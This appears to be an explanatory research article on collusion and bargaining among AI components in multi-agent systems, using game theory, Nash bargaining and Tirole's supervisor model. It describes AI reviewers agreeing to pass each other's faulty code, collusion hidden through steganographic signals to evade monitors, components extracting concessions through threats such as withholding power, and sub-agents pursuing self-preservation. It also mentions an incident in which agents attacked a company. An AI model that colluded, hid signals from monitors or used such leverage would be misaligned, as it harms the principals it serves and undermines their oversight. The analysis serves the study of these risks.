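# Bargaining and collusion among AI components with different objectives

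## Components, objectives and side agreements

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. In most current designs, the agents are large language models, programs that produce text and can operate tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. One agent plans the work, assigns parts of it to the others and combines their results. Such systems can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites company-reported figures of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 system.

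Agents that handle different parts of a job may have different objectives. Two of them may each score better by making a private agreement than by doing their parts well, much as firms in a cartel earn more by not competing. Such an agreement harms whoever commissioned the work.

### A system with two components

Suppose a company uses an AI system to maintain its software. The company is the *principal*, the party whose aims the whole system should serve. A *higher-level AI* coordinates the work and splits the software into two modules. Component A writes module 1, component B writes module 2, and each reviews the other's module. The higher-level AI merges whatever passes review and can overrule either component. The company scores each component on whether its own module passes and on the faults it finds in the other's.

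A *component* is a part of a larger AI system that makes some decisions itself and has its own objective, from training or instructions. Its *control domain* is the set of decisions that it alone makes. A's control domain is the code of module 1 and the verdict on module 2. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing collusion, defines this formally with a map α that assigns every decision variable x to exactly one agent, so that agent i controls the set of all x with α(x) = i. Exclusive control gives a component something to trade. B cannot approve its own module, so A's verdict is worth something to B. The coordinator can overrule A, but this reduces A's control only as far as the coordinator uses that power, so A decides the verdict in practice if the coordinator never rereads the code.

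A *side agreement* is an arrangement among components, or between a component and the higher-level AI, that the principal did not authorise. A and B might agree to approve each other's modules without checking them closely. If the company scores the coordinator on delivery dates, the coordinator might gain from joining in. Some side agreements are harmless. For example, A and B could adopt a common style for variable names without being asked, and the company would welcome it.

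### Where different objectives come from

The most direct source is the training reward, the number that a training procedure pushes a model to increase. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train a planning agent and a tool-using sub-agent as two separate models with two different rewards. For output in a valid format, the main agent receives

R(main) = α₁ · format + α₂ · correct

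and the sub-agent receives

R(sub) = β₁ · format + β₂ · correct(main) + β₃ · expert.

Invalid output earns zero in both cases. "Correct" compares the final answer with the known truth, and the sub-agent gets a copy of that score. "Expert" is another language model's grade for how well the sub-agent carried out its own subtask. The β₂ term rewards the sub-agent for the common result, but the sub-agent can raise the β₃ term by impressing the grader, whether or not the final answer improves. Hong and colleagues added the β₃ term to guide the sub-agent's use of tools, and the gap between the objectives is a by-product. It is hard to know how often commercial products contain such gaps. Zhang found that Moonshot has published how it trains its coordinating agent, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe how agents work together in their coding products without disclosing whether they train for coordination.

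Components that share one model can still have different objectives if they receive different instructions. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a single model to act as both planner and worker. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system, the surrounding software changes a worker's role, tools and standing instructions at every assignment, so an agent that has just finished browsing may next review another agent's findings. Under the definition in *SwarmBench* (2026), the coordinator of an agent swarm creates sub-agents during the run, with whatever roles, models and tools the task seems to need. The mix of objectives in such a swarm may not exist before the work begins, so nobody can inspect the team in advance.

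Components can also have separate owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with agents that work across organisational boundaries, for example when a buyer's agent places orders with a supplier's agent. Each agent has its own principal, and an agreement that suits both agents may hurt either firm or a third party, such as the firms' customers.

Finally, training can leave a model with goals that nobody specified. Nakamura and colleagues allow for hidden objectives of this kind and describe a partly compromised agent as one that behaves as if it maximised

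(1 − λ) · F(intended) + λ · F(hidden),

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent works wholly for the task, and at λ = 1 it ignores the task. The number is an auditor's description, and the agent computes nothing of the sort.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gave an early account of how conflicting goals can arise when an AI delegates to other AIs, by analogy with human organisations. In 2010, two agencies of the US government gave conflicting advice: the Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat. Similarly, when a chief executive delegates to departments, each department has reason to preserve itself and make the rest of the firm depend on it. Hendrycks expects the same among AIs. Dividing a goal into parts can distort it, since the parts may not add up to the original.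 Sub-agents also bring goals of their own, such as self-preservation or influence, which can give them reason to subvert the agents they depend on.

This argument is an analogy, and it depends on sub-agents having lasting goals. A sub-agent that a coordinator creates for a single search and then discards has little time to accumulate influence. Hendrycks is also mostly concerned here with sub-agents that work against each other or against their superior. Sub-agents that make agreements with each other are a different problem, and a worse one for a principal who relies on A and B to catch each other's mistakes.

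### Coordination, bargaining, failure and collusion

Much of what components do together is *authorised coordination*. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of its coding product, describes a lead agent whose teammates message each other directly and claim jobs from a shared list. When A tells B which functions module 1 will offer, the system is working as intended. Components could make a side agreement over the same channel, but because authorised coordination also uses it, direct messages alone are not evidence of one.

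*Bargaining* is how parties with partly opposed interests settle terms. It may be authorised, as between two firms' purchasing agents, or unauthorised. The terms depend partly on each party's disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Bargaining can break down even when a deal would have helped both sides. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a taxonomy from the Cooperative AI Foundation. A party unsure how much the other values an agreement has to weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both ask for too much. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to persist as AI improves, because it comes from incentives, not a lack of skill.

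Hammond and colleagues divide *failure to coordinate* into two cases. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for yielding to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require moving to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In conflict, the agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Miscoordination is common in practice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that vague instructions led sub-agents to duplicate each other's searches. So if both of the company's modules are full of bugs, collusion is one of several possible explanations, and usually not the first to check.

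*Collusion* is cooperation that benefits the agents or their objectives at the expense of the principal or of society. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and contrast this with the usual notion of secretive cooperation at others' expense. They expect AI collusion to differ from human collusion in three ways. It may be hard to ascribe intent to simple systems. Some collusion among AI agents may break no existing law. And the agents need not be rivals, since agents with compatible interests can collude when they are *jointly misaligned*, meaning that they want compatible things that the principal does not want.

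Members of a cartel are competitors, and each is tempted to undercut the rest, which is why cartels often fall apart. But if training has left components A and B both preferring code that looks finished over code that works, they have nothing to negotiate, and neither gains by exposing the other. A principal who relies on mutual suspicion to keep them honest has no protection in this case.

Some definitions of collusion are narrower. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses one from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. It objects that this wording implicitly assumes intention, and it adds a requirement that colluders communicate in some way. But the company loses just as much if A and B wave each other's code through without communicating, which is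 a good reason to prefer the wider definition. The drawback of the wider definition is that it leaves vague what counts as unwanted. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation among the open problems.

To measure collusion, Nakamura and colleagues define a coalition as a subset of at least two agents that coordinate. They call it Δ-collusive if its choices lower the intended objective by at least Δ from the best outcome. This shortfall is called *regret*, and in practice they measure it from what the system achieves in normal operation. Clumsy agents produce regret too, so the researchers also read the agents' conversations.

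### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is *explicit* when the parties communicate an agreement and *tacit* when they reach the same result without one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes tacit collusion in markets, where each agent observes the others' prices or bids, independently concludes that competing hard is unprofitable, and competes less aggressively. In steganographic collusion, agents hide signals in their choice of words or in the size and timing of their bids. Monitoring messages most easily catches collusion that agents communicate openly. Penalizing agents during training for collusion the monitor detects is risky because it rewards whatever form of collusion the monitor misses.

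The line between explicit and tacit collusion is hard to draw for AI agents, because a bid that carries a signal is both a message and a move. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, points out that when agents communicate in non-human channels, an observer may not notice that they are colluding, let alone which form the collusion takes. Hammond and colleagues also describe an agent that faces a close copy of itself, reasons that the copy will choose as it does, and cooperates for that reason. If A and B run on the same model, both could go easy on each other at their first encounter, with no message or history to observe.

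### Tools from machine learning and game theory

A language-model agent repeatedly reads text, chooses an action and reads the result. The model can use only what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can read at one time. Anthropic's research system has the lead agent save its plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A side agreement needs this kind of memory to outlast a conversation. An agent that starts afresh each time cannot punish a broken promise unless a file or a message board holds a record of it. Workers in *ArcticSwarm* keep the record of their past work when they change roles, so they are better able to keep a bargain and to punish a breach.

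Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. In the procedure of Hong and colleagues, the system attempts the same query K times and computes an advantage for each attempt, (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula doesn't consider how an attempt earned its reward. If attempts in which A and B happened to be lenient with each other scored higher, training would make that leniency more likely, even if no one, including A and B, had planned it.

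A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Take invented scores for A and B, with A's score first:

| | B reviews strictly | B waves code through |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews strictly | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A waves code through | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A and B each score 3 if both are lenient and 1 if both are strict. But each scores one point more by being strict, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the principal depends on A and B failing to cooperate.

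In a *repeated game*, the same parties interact over many rounds, and a choice in one round can affect how they are treated in later ones. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives the next round's score relative to the current one. Suppose A and B are both lenient until one of them turns strict, after which both stay strict. Keeping the bargain gives each a total discounted score of 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if δ is at least 1/3. A component that gives weight only to the current review has δ = 0, so the bargain fails. The bargain also fails if both components can identify the last round in advance. Both would be strict in that round, so neither would have a reason to be lenient in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.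 Even when δ is high enough to sustain the bargain, strict review in every round is also an equilibrium, so the bargain is not guaranteed.

Idowu and colleagues collect conditions for collusion from research on humans, and these fit this calculation: the parties are few, meet repeatedly and can see each other's conduct, all of them clearly gain, cheats face a credible punishment, and outside supervision is weak. Patience can have a similar effect on language models. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents colluded more strongly than a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one.

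### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal theory gives exact results under stated assumptions. The threshold of 1/3 holds for the scores in the table, but real components may not face such scores or take the future into account at all. Conceptual arguments like Hendrycks's can identify a way for things to go wrong and the assumption it depends on, such as lasting goals in sub-agents, but they can't establish how often it would happen.

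In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets the agents' instructions and rewards and can vary one condition at a time, so a change in behaviour has a known cause. The experiment still leaves open what happens inside the agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* acknowledges this limit but argues that competition authorities also police human executives' conduct without knowing their thoughts. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make this less likely but did not measure it directly. A result from one small game may also not carry over to other settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, says the foundation is unlikely to fund work that merely correlates some condition with collusion in a single setting.

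Observations from running systems, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, can show that agents coordinate on unintended aims without a researcher arranging it. But the observer usually has to infer the agents' objectives from incomplete records and cannot rerun events with one thing changed. Company documents need similar care. Zhang treats product manuals as evidence of how a system is put together, but as evidence of how it was trained only where they disclose this.

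Experiments on prevention can show that a measure reduced collusion among the agents tested, and how much it also reduced legitimate cooperation. They provide the weakest evidence on whether the effect lasts. Idowu and colleagues list agents that learn to evade detection as an unsolved problem, and a trial that ends before the agents have had time to adapt will overstate how well the measure works.

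## What a component can obtain by bargaining

The disagreement point mainly determines how much a component can get in return for using its control domain as another party would like. John Nash set out a formal theory of this in papers published in 1950 and 1953, and its mathematics applies to AIs as well as to people if numbers can represent each side's preferences.

### The Nash bargaining solution

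Nash considered two rational parties, equally skilled at bargaining, who can gain from more than one possible agreement. Let u₁ and u₂ be what they get from an agreement, and let (d₁, d₂) be the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where neither party accepts less than its disagreement payoff. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the theory, recall that economists before Nash tended to put the outcome down to a vague "bargaining ability". In Nash's model it depends only on the feasible payoffs, the disagreement point and the parties' attitudes to risk.

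Suppose a higher-level AI schedules the computing jobs in a company's data centre, and a component controls the power supply. If they cooperate, their payoffs total 10, and they can divide this total however they like, for example by transferring computing time. Without a deal, the higher-level AI runs a reduced schedule worth 4 to it, and the component gets 2. Since u₁ = 10 − u₂, the product is (6 − u₂)(u₂ − 2), which is largest at u₂ = 4. The higher-level AI gets the other 6. Each side receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus, so the component's share is

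u₂ = (10 + d₂ − d₁)/2.

The total stays at 10 in each of the following cases, and only the disagreement point changes.

| If there is no deal | Disagreement point | Higher-level AI gets | Component gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reduced schedule continues | (4, 2) | 6 | 4 |
| The component withholds power | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| The higher-level AI replaces the component | (5, 0) | 7.5 | 2.5 |

### Threats and replacements

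According to the formula, a component gains from anything that would hurt the other side more than itself. Withholding power lowers the higher-level AI's disagreement payoff by 2 and leaves the component's unchanged, so one unit moves to the component. If withholding power also lowered the component's disagreement payoff by 1, the disagreement point would be (2, 1) and the component would still get 4.5, which is better than 4. But the higher-level AI would then have to believe that the component would accept a loss to carry out its threat. Binmore and colleagues note that a party can dismiss a threat as bombast if the side making it would have no interest in carrying it out. Nash's own model of threats avoids this difficulty by assuming that both parties bind themselves to their threats before they negotiate.

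A component with a valuable control domain may not need to threaten. If the higher-level AI can work out that power would fail during a dispute, it has reason to offer 5 at the outset. Someone reading the messages would see a generous allocation and no threat.

The option to replace a component changes the split only if the substitute is worth more to the higher-level AI than what it already expects from bargaining. Suppose the higher-level AI can switch to a substitute worth 5 at any time, but the reduced schedule continues until it does. It already expects 6 from bargaining, so it has no reason to switch, and the split stays at 6 and 4. If the substitute were worth 7, the higher-level AI would get 7 and the component 3. Treating the 7 as a disagreement payoff, with 0 for the component, would wrongly predict 8.5 and 1.5. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested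 the two approaches, and the prediction that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would actually take it did well.

The split of 7.5 and 2.5 is correct if something beyond either party's control can end the talks. For example, the company's software might install the substitute at a random moment if the two sides have not agreed. Each refusal then carries a small risk of ending up at (5, 0), so (5, 0) is the proper disagreement point. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied models in which the parties take turns to make offers and are under pressure to agree, either from impatience or from the risk of breakdown. With either kind of pressure, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure becomes very small.

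Patience also affects the split. If the reduced schedule continues during the talks and the component discounts the future at twice the rate of the higher-level AI, the component gets a third of the surplus instead of half and ends up with about 3.3 instead of 4.

### The principal's loss

These calculations leave out the company. Suppose the component supplies extra power for jobs the company did not ask for, and in return the higher-level AI overlooks skipped maintenance. The company loses 8. The two AIs together gain 4 over the disagreement point (4, 2), so the three parties together lose 4. The deal is still *Pareto-optimal* for the two AIs, meaning neither could do better without the other doing worse.

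The company could try to deter such deals with a penalty. Without a threat, an expected penalty of just over 4 outweighs the joint gain. If the component can withhold power, the disagreement point is (2, 2), the joint gain from a deal is 6, and a penalty of 5 no longer deters it. So components that can do each other more damage have more reason to settle, and stopping them takes a larger penalty. The principal can also write contracts under which no side agreement leaves its parties better off, but this requires knowing a lot about what the parties can do.

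A failed negotiation can also be bad for the principal. If the two AIs can't agree and the component shuts off the power, the company's customers lose their service.

### Forms of agreement

The simplest arrangement is an exchange in which the higher-level AI gives the component computing time or a favourable evaluation, and the component keeps the power on. Whoever delivers first can be cheated, so the exchange works best in small instalments, as part of a repeated game between patient parties. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that this kind of cooperation can be brittle. They describe a model in which agents learn of each other's breaches through a network. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly went from all of the agents to none.

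Under *non-interference*, each side leaves the other's control domain alone. The higher-level AI doesn't audit maintenance, and the component doesn't question the job schedule. This lasts if each side can notice a breach and respond. It is much less stable if one side could disable the other in a single move, because the other couldn't retaliate. The parties might then take turns giving up their most damaging options, each checking that the other has taken its previous step before continuing. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this disarmament and point out that software agents could do it by adding code that rules out certain actions. The steps have to be arranged so that neither party gains by stopping partway, which is not always possible.

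With *delegated autonomy*, the higher-level AI lets the component make a decision itself, such as when to schedule its own maintenance. If the higher-level AI can revoke this permission at any time, the component has to trust it to keep the arrangement going. Making the transfer irreversible removes the need for that trust, but also makes it hard for the company to take the decision back.

The parties could also adopt a *merged objective* and have a single system pursue it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses this option for AI developers, who could build one joint system instead of separate systems designed to be compatible. A joint system has no rival to bargain with, but the developers still have to bargain over what it will pursue. The merger is stable only if neither party can pull out after seeing how events unfold.

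Finally, the higher-level AI may *override the component without a deal*. In the example, a well-informed higher-level AI would seldom want to, because some division of the 10 is better for both as long as an override leaves them with less than 10 in total. Override makes sense if it is worth more than any deal, if negotiation takes too long, or if the higher-level AI doesn't trust the component to deliver. It is possible only while substitutes exist. For a principal, override is often the best of the five outcomes, but only if the higher-level AI uses its power for the principal's benefit.

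### A merged objective when beliefs differ

An obvious way to merge two objectives is to give each a fixed weight and maximise the sum. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this is generally not Pareto-optimal when the parties have different beliefs. He considered two parties who jointly obtain a machine that will act for both of them. A policy for the machine is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses the action that maximises

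w₁ · P₁(observations so far) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations so far) · E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ is the probability of the machine's observations under party 1's beliefs, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the payoff party 1 expects under its own beliefs. The machine therefore estimates each party's payoff using that party's beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the party that better predicted the machine's observations.

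Suppose the two parties start with equal weights, and the machine observes something to which party 1 gave probability 0.8 and party 2 gave 0.2. The ratio of their weights becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4:1. A second observation with the same probabilities makes it 16:1. If both parties had given the same probabilities, the weights would not have changed, and the fixed sum would have worked.

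Critch explains the shift as a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from sharing. No fixed weights can produce this policy. Both want the bet in advance, but whoever gets no cake will then want to renegotiate. The same could happen between two components with a merged objective, so they would need some way to make the merger binding.

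A principal who audited the merged system at the start would see equal weights, but after two surprising observations one component's objective would count sixteen times as much as the other's.

Critch's result does not determine which starting weights the parties should choose. A policy that serves party 1 and ignores party 2 is also Pareto-optimal, and the result does not include what either party would get without an agreement. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from each other. In a real negotiation, as Critch acknowledges, a party may gain by misreporting its beliefs or exaggerating how well it could do alone.

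### How commitment can prevent agreement

A *commitment* binds a party's future conduct in a way that the other party can believe. It can win that party a larger share. If one side provably cannot accept less than 7 out of 10, the other must choose between 3 and no deal. But both sides may try this. If the higher-level AI commits to accepting no less than 6 and the component to no less than 5, their demands total 11 and no deal is possible. With the power off, they get 2 each, which is 6 less in total than they could have shared.

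*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how advanced AIs might bargain. In the model, each of two agents reports a demand and an *outside option*, which is what it will do if the demands are incompatible, such as leaving the contested resource alone or fighting over it. Each agent chooses a *program* beforehand that determines both. The program can be conditional. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if refused. Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to.

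Much of the strategy comes before bargaining begins, when an agent can commit to part of its program, gather more information, or develop new abilities to commit. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. Closing a channel can help because the other agent has little reason to make a commitment to influence an agent that won't learn of it. But if both agents close their channels, they may commit to incompatible demands.

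DiGiovanni allows for agents that may have mistaken beliefs about each other's commitments, so he does not assume that they reach an equilibrium. But he assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information and that only two agents interact at a time. The model also leaves out strategic choices by the human developers. These are large omissions for a component inside a company's system, where an engineer can rewrite the component's instructions overnight.

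A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposes graded punishment as a way for agents with incompatible demands to avoid destroying everything they are bargaining over. If both agents commit to taking 51% of a resource, each destroys some of what the other takes, in proportion to its own shortfall. In the reader's example, both end up with 47%, so they lose much less than they would in an all-out conflict. The agents would still need compatible rules for punishment. In an older model that Binmore and colleagues report, where backing down from a demand carries an uncertain penalty, raising that penalty does not necessarily make an impasse less likely.

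### Private information and different standards

Suppose a deal is worth 10 in total, and the higher-level AI can make one final offer but doesn't know how well the component could do without a deal. The higher-level AI's own disagreement payoff is 2, and it thinks the component's is 2 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3. If it offers 5, the component always accepts, and the higher-level AI keeps 5. If it offers 2, the component accepts two times in three, and the higher-level AI gets 8 with a deal and 2 without one, an average of 6. So it offers 2, and a third of the time they reach no deal and get 7 in total instead of 10.

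A rule that always gave the component 5 would solve the problem here, but in general no such rule exists. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), which concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. If it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade while also keeping participation voluntary, making honesty in each party's interest and using no outside money. Even the strongest language-model agents in the 2026 paper failed to achieve some of the possible gains from trade.

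According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents may also fail to agree because they have different standards for an acceptable agreement, such as the largest total or the most equal split. They could negotiate over which standard to use, but each standard favours one of them, so this negotiation can fail for the same reason. Human groups also differ in the divisions they propose. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, Western university students offered 42–48% on average, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

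The Center on Long-Term Risk expects incompatible standards to be more likely between systems developed independently. If so, components trained together should reach agreements more easily than components from different companies. This helps when the agreement is authorised, but it also makes side agreements easier.

### Almost aligned components

Preventing components from making agreements can harm the principal. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents want almost exactly what the principal wants but, without an agreement, produce the worst possible result. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part of a service. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers. The principal cares only about q. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus: 4 for choosing the lower number, 2 if the numbers are equal, and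 0 for choosing the higher one.

If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and they keep undercutting each other in this way. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the principal gets nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would end up there too. Their table uses a bonus of 4 to keep the numbers small, but with a longer scale of qualities, both agents still end up at 0 even if the bonus is an arbitrarily small part of the payoff.

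A binding agreement to choose 7 would be better for both agents and for the principal. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss ways to make such agreements hold, including repeated play and programs that read each other's code. One program cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent did in the simulation, so two copies of the program always cooperate. The same methods would let two reviewers enforce an agreement to pass each other's bad code. An agreement helps the principal only if it raises q, not just the agents' own scores.

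### Whether components are agents

All of these models begin with a fixed list of parties. But the component that controls the power supply may have parts, such as one that forecasts demand and one that switches generators on, each with its own objective. The terms it will accept then depend on a bargain among those parts. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same type of object and can represent goals and beliefs. It should also describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.

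Kulveit makes this case by going through existing theories in a dialogue with the language model Claude. Game theory has preferences and strategies but usually treats a coalition as a different kind of thing from a player. A framework called Cartesian frames is better suited to describing actions than beliefs or goals. Kulveit sees more promise in active inference, an approach from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs.

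Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) offer a partial answer in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. They form a composite agent by multiplying the members' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result to add up to 1. The composite is the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit requires. A member scores each outcome by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, and it benefits if its average score is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

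Two different agents can sometimes both benefit from merging when there are three or more possible outcomes, but never when there are only two. For example, suppose both agents give 90% to the same outcome, but one splits the rest 7% and 3% and the other splits it 3% and 7%. With equal weights, the composite gives about 90.8% to the shared favourite, and both agents score slightly better (about −0.381 instead of −0.386). Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of agents, no positive weights make everyone better off. However, the theory describes a single moment and doesn't include threats, promises or a principal. It can identify some mergers that could suit every member, but it can't predict whether the members would reach or keep one.

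A more basic objection to Kulveit is that components may not be agents at all. One reader replied that even a human mind is poorly described as a group of agents, and that future AI systems will have components with different abilities and tendencies that are not much like agents either. Kulveit expects the comparison with a composite mind to be reasonable. He judges whether something is an agent by whether treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does. One could test the power component by changing what it would get without a deal and seeing whether its demands change. If they don't, it has effectively no bargaining position, and an engineer would do better to look for an ordinary fault.

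### Where idealised models fall short

In a real system the analyst has to calculate the disagreement point, and a language model may not have stable preferences from which to calculate it. Bargaining models also make much less definite predictions when there are more than two parties. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and any division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. The theory therefore does not make a unique prediction for a swarm with dozens of sub-agents.

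Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how far language models depart from the theory in 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. With the cost of delay included, the negotiations wasted 21–34% of the achievable surplus. Rational parties would never agree to a contract that loses money for one side, but the weakest group of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

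Patience was important, as the theory predicted. The discount factors that Liang and Xu stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. The company that made the model also mattered, which no bargaining theory would have predicted. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

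A prompt can set an agent's patience, so whoever writes a component's instructions has some control over how well it bargains. In a swarm, the coordinator may write those instructions, and it could make its sub-agents impatient to keep more for itself. Liang and Xu told their agents to negotiate and gave them the payoff formulas, so their results don't show whether a component would start to bargain without being asked.

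## Collusion between a supervisor and those it supervises

In the data-centre example, the higher-level AI overlooked skipped maintenance in return for extra power. The company could reward the higher-level AI for honest reports, but it would need to know how large the reward must be. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model that gives an answer for any principal who relies on a supervisor to watch an agent. Economists have since used it to study corruption in bureaucracies, as *A theory of informative red tape* recounts.

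### Tirole's model

A company (the principal) employs a worker (the agent) and a foreman (the supervisor). The worker's output is θ + e, where θ is his productivity at this job and e is his effort. He knows both numbers, but the company sees only their sum. The foreman produces nothing herself, but she sometimes finds proof of θ, and the worker knows when she has. She can hide this proof but cannot forge it, so she can lie only by claiming she found nothing.

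Suppose θ is either 4 or 6, effort costs the worker e²/2, and each unit of output is worth 6 to the company. The most profitable effort is then 6 in both cases, which costs the worker 18. The less productive worker (θ = 4) makes 10 units and the more productive one (θ = 6) makes 12. The company would like to pay 18 either way, but it can't tell which worker it has. A productive worker can pretend to be unproductive by making 10 units with an effort of only 4, which costs him 8 and leaves him with 10 of the 18 he is paid. To get 12 units from him, the company has to leave him at least as well off, so it pays him 28. Economists call the extra 10 an *information rent*.

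If the foreman proves that θ is 6, the company can pay 18 instead of 28. Her report saves the company 10 and costs the worker 10, so he would pay her up to 10 to keep quiet. Proof that θ is 4 doesn't harm the worker, so he has no reason to pay her to hide it.

The company can reduce the rent by asking less of unproductive workers. If it asks them for 8 units instead of 10, a productive worker gains only 6 by pretending to be unproductive. The company earns 2 less from an unproductive worker and saves 4 on a productive one, which is worthwhile if the two are equally likely. The lower demand also leaves the productive worker with less to offer the foreman, but it means some profitable work goes undone.

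### The price of an honest report

Let R be the agent's gain from a suppressed report, and let k be the value to the supervisor of a transfer of 1 from the agent. Often k is below 1, because the parties have to disguise the transfer or because the supervisor has less use for what the agent can give. If the principal pays w for a report, the supervisor will keep quiet for a transfer t only if kt is more than w. The agent will pay at most R. Some transfer therefore suits them both whenever kR is greater than w, and to rule this out the principal must pay at least

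w = kR.

With R = 10 and k = 0.5, the company has to pay the foreman 5 and keeps half of what her report saves. If it offered her only 4, any transfer between 8 and 10 would leave her and the worker better off. With k = 1, it has to pay her 10, which is everything the report saves. The Nash bargaining solution could predict the transfer within the range, but whether the range exists doesn't depend on how well either party bargains.

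The reward may cost the company less than this suggests if it replaces part of the foreman's salary. If she finds proof against a productive worker one time in four, a reward of 10 adds 2.5 to her average pay, and the company could cut her salary by the same amount. A foreman who dislikes risk would want some compensation for the less certain income. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a trade-off between insuring the supervisor and deterring collusion. It uses this trade-off to explain the cost of side transfers, which Tirole assumed in a later model (1992). In this account the cost depends on how much is at stake, so k need not be the same for large and small bribes.

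If the company punishes the worker, it must pay the foreman more to report honestly. Suppose it fines the worker 6 when the foreman exposes him. R then rises from 10 to 16, and with k = 0.5 the necessary reward rises from 5 to 8. Rewards are also dangerous if the foreman can forge evidence, because she could collect 5 by falsely accusing an unproductive worker, or demand a payment from him for not doing so.

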